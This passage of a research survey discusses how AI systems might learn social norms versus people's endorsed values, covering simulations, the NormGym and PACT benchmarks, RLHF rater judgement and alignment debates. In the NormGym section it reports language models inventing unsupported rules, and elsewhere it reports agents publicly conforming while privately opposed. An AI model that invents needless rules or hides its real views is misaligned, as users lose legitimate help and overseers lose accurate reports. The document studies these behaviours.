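In *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate both what a person values and how far the person lets a norm override those values. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000 units. The responder can either accept and keep the rest, or reject the demand, leaving both with nothing.

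The proposers were simulated. Each demanded

d = wV + (1 − w)N

where V is what the proposer's own values recommend, given how much it cares about wealth and fairness, and N is its estimate of what others find acceptable. It sets N halfway between the lowest demand that responders have rejected and the highest they have accepted. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a proposer with w = 1 ignores the norm.

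A learner cannot infer both V and w from a single demand. Suppose responders have rejected 620 and accepted 500, so N is 560. A proposer with V = 700 and w = 0.5 demands 630, and so does a greedier proposer with V = 840 and w = 0.25, who gives the norm more weight. If the responder accepts 630, N rises to 625, and the two proposers next demand about 663 and 679. The learner can tell the proposers apart only because their estimate of the norm has changed.

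The learning algorithm in this study had the formula and a record of every demand and reply. It tested more than 19,000 combinations of preferences and weights and kept those that fitted best. After ten rounds, a single best combination remained in 57.4 per cent of cases. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then let the algorithm request more information when several combinations remained.

| What the learner did | Cases with a single best answer | Average number of extra questions or rounds |
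|---|---|---|
| Watched ten rounds | 57.4% | None |
| Then played as responder, choosing replies that varied the norm | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| Or asked what the proposer would demand if an earlier reply had been different | 83.5% | 1.8 |

When the learner could directly set what the proposer believed the norm to be, the share rose to an average of 97 per cent. Similarly, one could tell the tie wearer how many of his colleagues object to going without a tie, then watch what he does.

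These results come from simulated people whose decision rule was already built into the learner. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adjusted the simulation so that average demands and acceptances were fairly close to those in a collection of 5,950 human decisions, but they did not test whether the method recovers any actual person's values. They also warn that people might find it hard to imagine a different reply to an offer they had made earlier.

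The weight w measures how much a norm influences someone, not how much they approve of it, though it comes closer to endorsement than anything in the other models. One proposer may demand less after a rejection because they think the lower demand is fair, while another may do so to avoid another round with no money. Both would have a low w in this model.

### Learning several rules at once

Real groups have many norms, and *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) tests whether a learner can infer several of them together. Its simulated agents collect apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Each agent earns its own rewards, mainly from eating apples, and subtracts a penalty for breaking any norm it believes in. The learner assumes the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms. If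 an agent passes by apples it could easily have eaten, the learner becomes more confident that a norm forbids eating them.

In the main test, three experienced agents followed five norms. One forbade taking apples from another agent's territory, and another required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river soon after pollution exceeded 30 per cent. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and updated its confidence in each of 68 possible norms. It accepted any norm to which it gave a probability of at least 95 per cent.

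On average, the newcomer found 83 per cent of the five norms in force, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. This implies that it accepted about four real norms and about nine others. Some of the others did little harm because they followed from a real norm. For example, agents that clean the river when it is 30 per cent polluted will also clean it at 40 per cent. Others were mistakes, such as a ban on moving while the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. The newcomer concluded that this ban existed because the agents kept the river clean, so it never saw anyone move at that level of pollution.

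The newcomer also missed a real norm because the norm was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners first and often failed to pay them. After 300 steps, the newcomer was on average only 40 per cent confident that the norm existed. A person watching an office could make the same mistake about a rule that everyone accepts but few manage to keep, such as answering every email within a day.

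In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan began with three novice agents and no norms. The agents tried out possible norms at random, and each took the others' behaviour as evidence of what was required. They came to agree on a set of norms, many of them "silly" in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' sense. The agents could not punish one another and did not need to want these rules. They followed them because the researchers had given them a dislike of breaking any rule they believed was in force, and each agent's obedience convinced the others that the rule was in force.

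The model separates an agent's rewards from its aversion to breaking norms. The learner infers only which norms exist, not how averse each agent is to breaking them. Even if it did infer this, a strong aversion could come from approval of the norm, guilt or fear.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning makes a similar division for a single demonstrator. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as inferring hidden constraints from demonstrations by experts who respect them. The reward represents what the expert is trying to achieve, and the constraint represents what she will not do to achieve it. If a woman hurries to the station every morning but always walks around a lawn in her way, a learner could explain her route by a reward for arriving early and a constraint against crossing the lawn.

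Separating reward from constraints is useful because the learner can change one and keep the other. If a woman who walks around lawns moves to a town without any, the learner can still predict that she will take the fastest route. But it has to decide which parts of her behaviour to attribute to reward and which to constraints. She may be obeying a "keep off the grass" sign, or she may dislike getting her shoes wet. Calling the lawn a constraint doesn't show which is true, or whether she agrees with the sign.

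### Learning the values of a group from its behaviour

Other recent studies do not model norms separately. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used IRL to learn how willing two groups of US adults were to help a stranger. One group was 190 people who identified as White, and the other was 110 who identified as Latino. Each participant played a one-minute cooking game with a partner who was secretly a computer program. Players scored points by putting three onions in a pot and delivering the soup. The partner had to walk further for onions, and asked for help by displaying an exclamation mark. Participants could pass onions across a counter, but lost time by doing so.

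In the first round, Latino participants passed 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues extracted 2,958 short sequences of play, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion, and inferred a reward function for each group. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot was worth 1, an onion in the other player's hands was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants.

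They then gave these numbers to programs that could keep money or donate it to a poorer agent. The program with the function learned from Latino participants donated more often. Oliveira and colleagues present this as evidence that a system can carry values learned in one task into another. But no people played the donation game, so the programs' choices can't be compared with human behaviour. The researchers themselves had also decided to treat money as equivalent to onions.

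The learned numbers describe what people did, but may not describe what they valued. A participant might have passed an onion because she wanted the other player to do well, or because she thought it would be rude to ignore a request. The algorithm could not assign a reward to the call for help, so if some participants shared only because the other player had asked, it could represent this only as a liking for sharing. The resulting program would then give money to an agent that had not asked for any.

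Other results from the same experiment suggest that sharing depended partly on circumstances. In the second round, participants changed places with the partner, who helped only some of them. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than they had in the first, while the rest did not. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round, which supplied the data for IRL. The groups also differed in other ways, such as gender. Women made up 78 per cent of White participants and 52 per cent of Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues name gender as another influence on behaviour in the game.

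They acknowledge that they measured only behaviour and that someone would still have to test how well such a model reflects people's actual values. Their model has no term for norms or for endorsement.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a more detailed description. They start with a list of named values and learn two things from behaviour and from comparisons between courses of action. One is what each value means in a particular setting, expressed as a score for how well an action serves it. The other is how much weight each agent gives to each value. The reward for an agent is the weighted sum

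R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

where Rᵢ is the score for value i and wᵢ is the weight the agent gives it. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated travellers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

The weights could show that two people who act differently care about the same things in different proportions, which a single reward function for a whole group would hide. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues designed the method for agents who act mainly on their values. If the list contained "comfort" and "respectability", the method would give the reluctant tie wearer a high weight on respectability, even if he doesn't care about it at all and wears a tie only because he fears his manager.

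### NormGym

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar norm. A system that learned about queues in training might stand in line without learning anything from the people around it, so the team invented 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or queueing in a zigzag.

The system enters a café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents. It has 200 steps to learn the norm while carrying out tasks such as ordering at the counter and leaving. Nothing prevents an agent from breaking the norm, but a red X marks any agent that does. Most of the other agents obey, but at least one does not know the norm and sometimes breaks it, so the system can learn from other agents' mistakes as well as its own. At the end, the system keeps a written statement of the norm it has inferred.

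The newcomer then faces new tasks in the café and in another place, such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues designed these tasks so that taking the shortest route would always break the norm. The main score is the share of trials in which the newcomer finishes its task without a violation.

| | Café | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
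| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four smaller open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Route planner that does not know the norm | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. Fifty people also took the test, on half of the norms, and scored 88 per cent. This is not a fair comparison with the models, because Li and colleagues counted only the best human performance on each norm, to show that people could solve the tasks.

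The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from other agents' punishments, and hardly at all from seeing others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents had to stay more than six cells away from members of other groups. It then saw other agents come closer 173 times without being punished, but dropped the idea only after a red X appeared on its own agent. A learner that updated as in the tie example would have dropped it much sooner. People who took the test said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

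Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training raised its score only a little, from zero to 13.7 per cent at best, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Like Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer, the models also inferred norms that did not exist. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the rules in the models' final statements. It classified 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's rules as unsupported additions and another 29 per cent as repetitions of the task instructions. For example, Claude Opus 5 correctly described one queueing norm but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid.

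The models did more than copy what they saw, however. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored perfectly on six of the norms and never identified the habit as the norm, although on one of the other two it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the pauses.

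Endorsement plays no part in NormGym. The agents that obey the norm do so because their program rules out every forbidden move, and the one that disobeys does so because its program does not contain the norm. The simulation issues the sanction, a red X, automatically, so no agent decides to punish another. A sanction is therefore perfect evidence of what the norm forbids, but it does not show what any agent thinks of the norm.

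### Whether finding a norm shows who endorses it

A system could score perfectly on NormGym without knowing anything about who likes wearing ties. It could learn an office's dress code within a morning, including which days it covers and whether it applies to visitors, but it would have to guess which employees would vote to keep the rule.

Discovering the norm stops the learner from concluding that a man who wears a tie likes ties, but it does not show that he dislikes them. The learner's estimate of his preference returns almost to its original assumption about men in general, so the estimate is only as accurate as that assumption.

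Once the learner accounts for the norm, breaches are more informative than compliance. In the tie example, the learner starts with a 30 per cent probability that a man likes ties. This rises to 32 per cent if he wears one under the dress code and falls to 13 per cent if he does not. A breach is still ambiguous, because he may be new and unaware of the dress code, like the agent in NormGym that breaks a norm it has never learned. Punishment is also less informative in an office than in NormGym, since a cold remark may come from someone who privately dislikes the dress code.

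Researchers could test algorithms by giving each simulated agent a private opinion of the norm and making some agents comply only when others can see them. The learner would observe the agents both together and alone, then predict how each would vote on the norm in a secret ballot. The researchers could check these predictions against the opinions they had assigned. But success would show only that the learner could recover opinions from behaviour the researchers had programmed, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' learner did. To test it on people, researchers would have to run a real secret ballot and compare the results with the learner's predictions.

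## Language models trained on human text and feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing, then adjust it using raters' judgements, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A norm that people follow without endorsing could influence the model at either stage. People may write things in public that they don't believe, and raters may pick the reply they think an assistant ought to give rather than the one they would want.

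### What people are willing to write

Suppose that 20 of the 100 men in an office like ties and 80 dislike them. On the company's message board, 10 of the men who like ties post praise for them. Of the men who dislike ties, 4 post complaints and 16 post praise to look respectable. A model trained to imitate the board would praise ties in about 87 per cent of its posts, matching the 26 of 30 on the board. Much of this distortion comes from the men who stay silent, since even among the 14 sincere posts, 10 are favourable.

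Researchers have measured the first step in this process, the gap between what people say in public and in private. In Willer and colleagues' experiment, students graded a nonsensical essay much higher in front of a group than in private. The last step follows from the training method, since a model that predicts text well will write each thing as often as people do.

The step in between is conjecture, because much of the text that developers collect is unlike a company message board. On an anonymous forum, a man can complain about ties without risk. Novels describe what their characters think but would never say. Training text may also include the results of published surveys, which reveal private opinion. On some subjects, text may even exaggerate dissent, because people with a grievance have more reason to write.

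A model that imitates public statements might still estimate private opinion correctly when asked. Researchers could test this with questions for which they have both people's private answers and their guesses about one another's answers. In the Riyadh experiment, 87 per cent of the men privately supported women working, but their average guess was 63 per cent. An estimate near 63 would suggest that the model had picked up the public impression, and one near 87 would suggest that it had not. The test would need a new survey, because the model might reproduce a published result. The survey should also include some questions to which most people privately answer no, because a model that is merely unsure may underestimate every large majority.

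A more direct test would be to collect signed and anonymous statements from the same people, train one copy of a model on each set, and compare the two copies' estimates of what these people think. None of the language model studies discussed below did either.

### What raters think an assistant ought to say

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters usually judge how good a reply is as a reply of a certain kind. For example, developers ask them how well it follows the instructions or whether it is harmful. A rater can answer such questions without wanting the reply herself, just as a vegetarian can judge whether a steak is well cooked.

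People's answers therefore depend on what they are asked. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, most users say they would personally enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers may be a good guide to what they would enjoy, but not to what they would think is right once they had considered the law and the interests of writers.

Mixing the two kinds of judgement creates the same problem as mixing a man's liking for ties with his fear of disapproval. Let u be how much more a rater would like reply A than reply B for her own use, and let g be how much more suitable she thinks A is for an assistant. If both affect her choice, the Boltzmann-rational model gives

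ln(P(A)/P(B)) = β(u + g)

Suppose β = 1, reply A is blunt and reply B is polite. One rater likes the blunt reply 1 unit more than the polite one but considers it 2 units less suitable for an assistant. Another dislikes bluntness by 1 unit and has no opinion about what suits an assistant. Both pick the polite reply 73 per cent of the time, so the same reward function would fit both raters' choices, even though the first would prefer a blunt assistant at home.

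Developers do ask raters to apply such standards. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that the raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, had to consider whether replies were helpful, honest and harmless. The developers then reduced the raters' feedback to a single reward. How far raters' choices differ from what they would want for themselves is conjecture, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer an argument but no measurements.

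An unendorsed norm enters the data only if raters apply a standard they privately oppose, perhaps because they expect a supervisor to check their work. Even a large difference would not mean that the model had learned such a norm, because the first rater may sincerely believe that assistants should be polite to everyone, including people like her who don't need it.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by having the same raters compare the same pairs of replies under three conditions. In the first, they would follow the company's guidelines, knowing that a supervisor would see their picks. In the second, they would do the same anonymously. In the third, they would pick replies for their own use. Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of being watched, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the role. A secret vote on the guidelines would then show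 whether the raters endorsed them. Neither Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nor Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran such an experiment.

### What people ask for in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale instead looked at what people write when they aren't limited to two options. They analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Each answer was a few sentences on the core principles that an AI language model should always try to follow.

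Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted sourced facts that experts agree on, some wanted to hear all sides, and others wanted unpopular claims they thought political correctness suppressed. Three such people choosing the "more truthful" of two replies could be applying three different standards.

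On other subjects, people openly disagreed. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 did not, and the rest had mixed views. If the 207 people with a clear view each compared a human-like reply with a plainer one and always chose according to that view, they would choose the human-like reply 63 per cent of the time. A single reward function fitted to those choices would give the human-like reply the higher score for everyone, and a model trained to maximise that score would talk like a person even to the 76 who did not want this.

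Many people also attached conditions. One wrote that AI should not use abusive language "unless expressly requested", and another that it should never sound human unless asked to. A reward model normally scores a reply together with the request that prompted it, so it could learn the first exception if the data included requests for abusive language. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore go too far when they argue that comparisons between two replies cannot capture such conditions. The comparisons still would not record why a rater picked one reply, how much she cared, or whether she was thinking of herself or the public.

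The written answers have a similar weakness. The question asked for principles that an AI should follow whatever the task, so people may have answered as rule-makers rather than as users. A few distinguished what users want from the "greater good", but the question did not require this. The answers also averaged only 40 words, and two people who sorted a sample of them into value categories agreed only moderately.

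Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations that PRISM's participants had with language models. Twelve replies made factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that comparisons may therefore make models less truthful even though users want the truth. Two cases are very weak evidence, and the users may not have noticed the mistakes. If so, their picks misrepresented what they wanted because they lacked knowledge, not because they were following a norm.

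### PACT: a cultural norm against a personal preference

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested what finished models do when a norm and a preference conflict. In one item from its test, PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off), the custom at a meal in India is to wait for the host, but someone would rather start while the food is hot. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

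The researchers took the customs from two existing datasets and had another language model, GPT-4o, write a plausible preference against each one. They produced 318,720 items by varying the country, age and gender of both the person acting and the person affected. They tested GPT-5.4-mini and five small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek families.

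The models differed greatly. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed preferences most often, while Mistral almost always chose the custom. Each item also came in three versions, depending on who preferred to ignore the custom. In a separate test of larger models, the average results were:

| Who prefers to ignore the custom | How often the models allowed it |
|---|---|
| Only the person acting | 1.9% |
| Only the person affected | 8.7% |
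| Both | 26.2% |

The last row is the closest PACT comes to an unpopular norm, since neither person wants to follow the custom. The larger models still chose to follow it about three-quarters of the time. They may sometimes have been right, because other guests might object. But a human adviser would probably ask whether anyone else was there, and PACT does not allow that response.

On average, the models allowed strong preferences, such as those about health or privacy, about as often as low-stakes ones, such as convenience (23.5 and 24.4 per cent). Borah and colleagues sorted the preferences by keyword, so some may be in the wrong group. The averages also don't show how the models differed. Even so, models that weighed a custom against what people want should have allowed a medical diet more often than a wish to save time.

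Borah and colleagues report that the models' choices shifted by 7.8 per cent with the country where the scene took place, but by only 1 per cent with the age of the people in it and 0.7 per cent with their gender. The models allowed preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings and followed custom more in South Asia, East Asia and the Middle East. They were also more lenient when the person acting came from abroad, as people often are with visitors.

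Llama followed custom most often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. In the surveys of women's work outside the home, most of the Saudi men privately supported it, but most of the villagers in north-west Bangladesh did not. People in two countries with a reputation for strict norms can therefore differ in whether they endorse those norms. The surveys do not show that Llama was wrong about any item in PACT, which is mostly about everyday etiquette.

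This pattern could arise because public text portrays some countries as bound by tradition, but PACT cannot confirm that explanation. Borah and colleagues also mention prompt wording and how developers tuned the models as possible causes. The mix of customs also differs between countries, and people everywhere may treat a religious ritual as more binding than a dining habit.

Comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, gives some evidence about the second route. Tuning did not consistently make models more deferential to norms. Llama became much more willing to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more willing, while DeepSeek and especially Mistral moved towards custom. The comparison does not isolate the effect of raters, because tuning can also include training on example answers, and the researchers had only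 the developers' brief public descriptions of their tuning.

Borah and colleagues also recruited 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each scenario, participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. The two answers differed only modestly overall. Brazilians and Indians said they would allow the preference more often than they thought appropriate. Americans and South Africans did the reverse, perhaps because they chose to be polite even when they did not think they had to be.

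The models separated the two questions more sharply than people did. They allowed the preference in 32.6 per cent of answers about personal choice but only 15.3 per cent of those about what was appropriate. These models therefore do not simply assume that people would do what is proper, and if anything may exaggerate how often the two conflict.

But neither question measures endorsement. A woman who would wait for her host may think the custom is silly, and one who would start eating may approve of it but be very hungry. To measure endorsement, the researchers would have to ask a third question, such as whether she would like the custom to continue, and have the models predict the answers.

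The models were also poor at recognising which scenarios divided people. They could often match the majority's choice, but the variation in a model's answers correlated with the variation in people's answers at 0.24 at best. Participants disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country. A user who asks about customs in her own country may therefore get a confident answer to a question on which people there disagree.

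### Learning a community's norm from context

A model whose training gave it a false picture of a group might still learn the group's norms by taking part in its conversations. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. A small model played a newcomer trying to answer difficult multiple-choice questions. Two other agents shared reasoning that improved its answers, but only if its message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they replied "No response."

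The researchers invented 48 norms that were unlikely to appear in a model's training data, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with "brimble". They call these "silly norms", using the term as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do. The refusal did not indicate which rule the newcomer had broken, just as a cold look in an office might not show a new employee that the trouble is his missing tie.

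A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. It did better when the researchers added a separate component that edited its messages to fit the norm. They tried four designs, including one that copied the style of the other agents' messages and one that compared messages the agents had accepted with messages they had refused. All four helped, but how much depended on the model and the kind of norm.

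Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these as well, and the better it followed the norm, the more habits it copied. In one case, the component wrote a rule that combined the required symbol with another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only habits. Comparing accepted and refused messages reduced this copying but did not stop it.

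Copying did harm when the habits took up many words. In a further test, the newcomer had a limit of 200 words, and some agents had habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomer and its editing component were both told about the limit. With the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer's accuracy and its compliance with the norm both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which young children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a drawback.

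Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it a group enforces. In NormGym, however, GPT-5.6 Sol usually ignored irrelevant habits. The two tests used different models and different kinds of norm. The newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' test also had only two agents to learn from, so if one of them had a habit, the newcomer had little evidence that it was optional.

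A newcomer that copies habits may also misread a group by mistaking one member's quirk for a rule everyone follows. As in NormGym, the other agents had no opinions about the rules for a newcomer to discover.

### Groups of agents that oppose a norm

Other researchers have given language-model agents an opinion to hide. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, described earlier, each group of 20 agents included 16 that privately opposed a policy and 4 that supported it. Before the discussion, the experimenter asked each agent for its true opinion and promised that nobody else would see the answer. The agents then spoke in front of the group.

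On average, most of the members who were assigned an opinion against the policy did not openly oppose it, whichever model played them. Someone who read only the discussion would conclude that most members accepted a policy that 80 per cent of them opposed. The first route assumes this distortion in human text, but here the experimenter produced it deliberately.

Some of the conformity came from the instructions. The experimenter told agents who opposed the policy that they wanted to fit in and not be "the difficult one", and gave them reasons to think they were in the minority. Without both of these, conformity was lower but still ranged from 52 to 92 per cent. Neutral statements also counted as conforming, so some agents may have been avoiding the subject rather than publicly endorsing the policy.

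The agents conformed about as much when a policy had only weak support from their peers as when it came from an authority. If they had been weighing penalties, as people do in Kuran's model, a more powerful authority should have silenced more of them. They may have conformed because developers trained them to be agreeable, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

After the discussion, a dissenter announced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. A scenario counted as a cascade if open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 48 per cent of scenarios with GPT-4o, in no more than 26 per cent with any other model, and never with Kimi-K2.7. The paper concludes that such simulations may make norms look more stable than they are in human societies, where a false consensus can collapse suddenly.

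The comparison is uncertain. The best-known human cases, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, are famous because the consensus collapsed, and many lone dissenters must have spoken up without causing a collapse. A fairer test would give the same 100 scenarios to groups of people who really oppose the policies, have one person speak out, and count how often the others follow.

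## Arguments over whether AI should learn norms, preferences or endorsed values

Suppose a learner has all the information that researchers have struggled to measure about an office dress code, including that nearly all the men comply and that most of them privately oppose it. Its designers still have to decide whether it should follow the dress code, act on what the men privately want, or follow whatever rule they would agree to. Counting social penalties as part of a man's reward describes what he will choose under the dress code, but doesn't settle whether a machine should support it.

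### Learning the norms in force

Some alignment researchers argue that machines should learn norms because values are too hard to learn. People struggle to say what they value, and may not know. But children learn norms such as not littering or taking other people's things, so learning norms must be possible. Progress is also easier to check with norms than with values, since researchers already know many norms and can test whether a system follows them.

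The argument for learning norms separates learning what to do from learning what not to do. It holds that ordinary AI research already works on the first, and that failure at the second is more likely to cause catastrophe. Most norms are prohibitions, and many are unstated. A cleaner's contract doesn't mention the vases, but both sides assume that she won't break them on purpose. A system that filled such gaps the way people do might avoid catastrophe even if it knew little about what makes a life go well. People would stay in charge, use such systems as tools, and take their time working out their values.

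Even the modest proposal that AI should learn norms has problems. A robot that applied norms too literally might stay out of a burning flat because nobody had invited it in. Some norms are also safe only because people's skills are limited. A norm that lets people say anything others find interesting does little harm among humans, but a more skilled machine might use it to hold people's attention against their interests.

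Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers behind the theory of silly rules, makes a more ambitious case in her talk *Alignment is social* (2025). She objects that most alignment methods treat values as something to extract from people's heads or from documents. In her view, groups first settle shared judgements about what is acceptable, and these judgements then shape what is in people's heads. Groups reach these judgements through institutions, by which she means anything from a conversation round a fire to a supreme court.

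Hadfield therefore wants machines to have what she calls normative competence, the ability to enter any community and work out what it accepts. A fixed list of norms cannot replace this ability. An image generator tuned to avoid drawing only white men may apply that rule even when someone asks for German soldiers of 1943, whereas a human illustrator would know not to or would ask what the picture was for. Norms also change, as they did with masks during the COVID pandemic. She argues that machines should keep up by paying special attention to what people punish, because punishment sustains norms.

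In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues start by rejecting the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would converge on the same values. They take the image of the quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing one together rather than to seeing some deep truth more clearly. Each community is a patch with its own norms, stitched to the others by conventions, courts and habits of compromise.

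Leibo and colleagues argue that a society can work even if many of its members only act as if they agreed with its rules. Some accept a judge's ruling because they respect the procedure, others because the state would force them to, and others out of self-interest or habit. Leibo and colleagues therefore want designers to ask how people can live together instead of looking for one set of human values. On this view, whether a machine has behaved well depends on the setting in which it is used. A mildly offensive joke may suit an assistant for comedy writers but not one that provides technical support.

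Leibo and colleagues also deny that a person's values exist independently of norms. In a comment under the essay, one of them gives the example of someone who prefers rock to classical music because she grew up hearing rock at home and going to concerts with friends. They add that people cannot easily tell which of their own culture's rules support cooperation and which are silly, because the group punishes breaches of both in the same way. If they are right, a machine that tried to separate people's real values from the norms they follow might find only values that earlier norms had produced.

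### When most people oppose the norm

A machine that learns the norms people follow may help an unpopular norm persist. An assistant that learned from the behaviour of the Saudi husbands described earlier might have stopped showing their wives jobs outside the home. The men would then have had one more reason to believe that their neighbours disapproved of women taking such jobs. Learning from what people punish wouldn't necessarily solve this, since people also punish breaches of norms they oppose.

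Machines that enforced the norms they learned could help spread them. Suppose two of a disbeliever's eight neighbours in Centola, Willer and Macy's simulation enforce the norm, so the pressure on the disbeliever is 2/8, or 0.25. If every agent also had an assistant that counted as a ninth neighbour and enforced the norm, the pressure would rise to 3/9, or 0.33. If the disbelievers' convictions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.38, the share who comply would rise from 66 to 88 per cent, and the share who also enforce the norm from 33 to 55 per cent. The simulated believers stop enforcing the norm once everyone around them complies, but a machine might continue.

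Designers could build a machine that follows norms without enforcing them. It could help a man choose a tie and say nothing about his colleague's open collar. This design fits less easily with Hadfield's account, in which members of a group learn what to punish partly because the others may punish anyone who fails to punish violations. A newcomer that fully mastered such a group's norms would also learn to make cold remarks about the open collar.

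She herself argues that a machine should align with a community's whole system for deciding what is acceptable, including how the community revises its judgments. When an audience member asked whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms, she replied that people would have to settle that through their institutions. She also suggests that juries of ordinary people could assess how machines behave. Jurors voting in secret might reveal that most people oppose a norm that the jurors might simply repeat if they spoke in turn.

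Another questioner worried that once machines did the work, institutions would depend less on people's cooperation and so drift away from what people want. Hadfield replied that machines can respect institutions without voting or sitting on juries, though she conceded that societies may have made a similar mistake by giving corporations too much influence. Her reply doesn't fully answer the worry, because people can end an unpopular norm by no longer following it, and they lose some of this power if machines keep following it for them.

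Leibo and colleagues can reply that opposition to a norm is not always a reason to drop it. Their example of obedience backed by force is the desegregation that the US federal government imposed after *Brown v. Board of Education*. Many white residents complied without endorsing it, and few people would now want a machine to have sided with them. One reader objected that some practices are atrocities even if a community considers them essential to its culture. The essay's answer to the charge of relativism is that the content of norms can vary while societies still defend ways of settling conflicts and condemn certain extreme acts, such as war crimes.

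These replies work best when people know that they disagree. In a case of pluralistic ignorance, nobody takes the dress code to court or proposes a compromise, because each man thinks he is the only one who minds. Leibo and colleagues want machines to learn from approval and sanctions, but the men falsify both. Their approach would need a way to find out private opinion, such as a regular secret poll, before its methods for managing conflict could help.

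This objection does not defeat the more modest argument, since a machine that helps to preserve a dress code causes no catastrophe. But some norms that people follow under pressure, such as honour killing, are catastrophic for their victims. Designers who told a machine not to follow such norms would be relying on a value judgement that did not come from the norms.

### Looking behind compliance

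The best-known proposal for going beyond present conduct is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. He defined it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. A machine would act on what humanity would want after improving in these ways. This would deal with pluralistic ignorance, because people who knew more would know what their neighbours thought. The ten men in the office would learn that they all disliked ties, and none would wish to keep the dress code for the others' sake.

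Nobody knows how to carry out this procedure or what it would recommend. A reader of the quilt essay defended the procedure, saying that it acts only where people's values already cohere and does not impose coherence. A co-author replied that somebody has to turn the idea into a working method and will judge what coheres by the standards of their own culture, so the result would look just like an imposition to people from another culture.

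*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that a list of preferences lumps values together with addictions, fads and social pressure. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the choice looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. Economists have tried to correct preferences by setting aside choices that people make when addicted or misinformed. The paper objects that economists must then decide what counts as addiction or full information, and that they cannot decide this from preferences alone.

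The paper's alternative is "thick" models of value, which also represent why people hold a value and how it relates to other values. One existing method uses a language model to interview people about difficult requests, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would attend to in choosing the reply, such as whether the words are kind, rather than whether they are for or against abortion. A criterion counts as a value only if the person uses it in choosing and doesn't treat it merely as a means to something else.

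By this test, "wears a tie" would not be a value for the reluctant man, because he wears it only to avoid remarks. It might point to a value for someone who wears one to show respect to his clients. But the interviewer has to rely on what each man says, and the reluctant man may also claim to be showing respect. The paper describes thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

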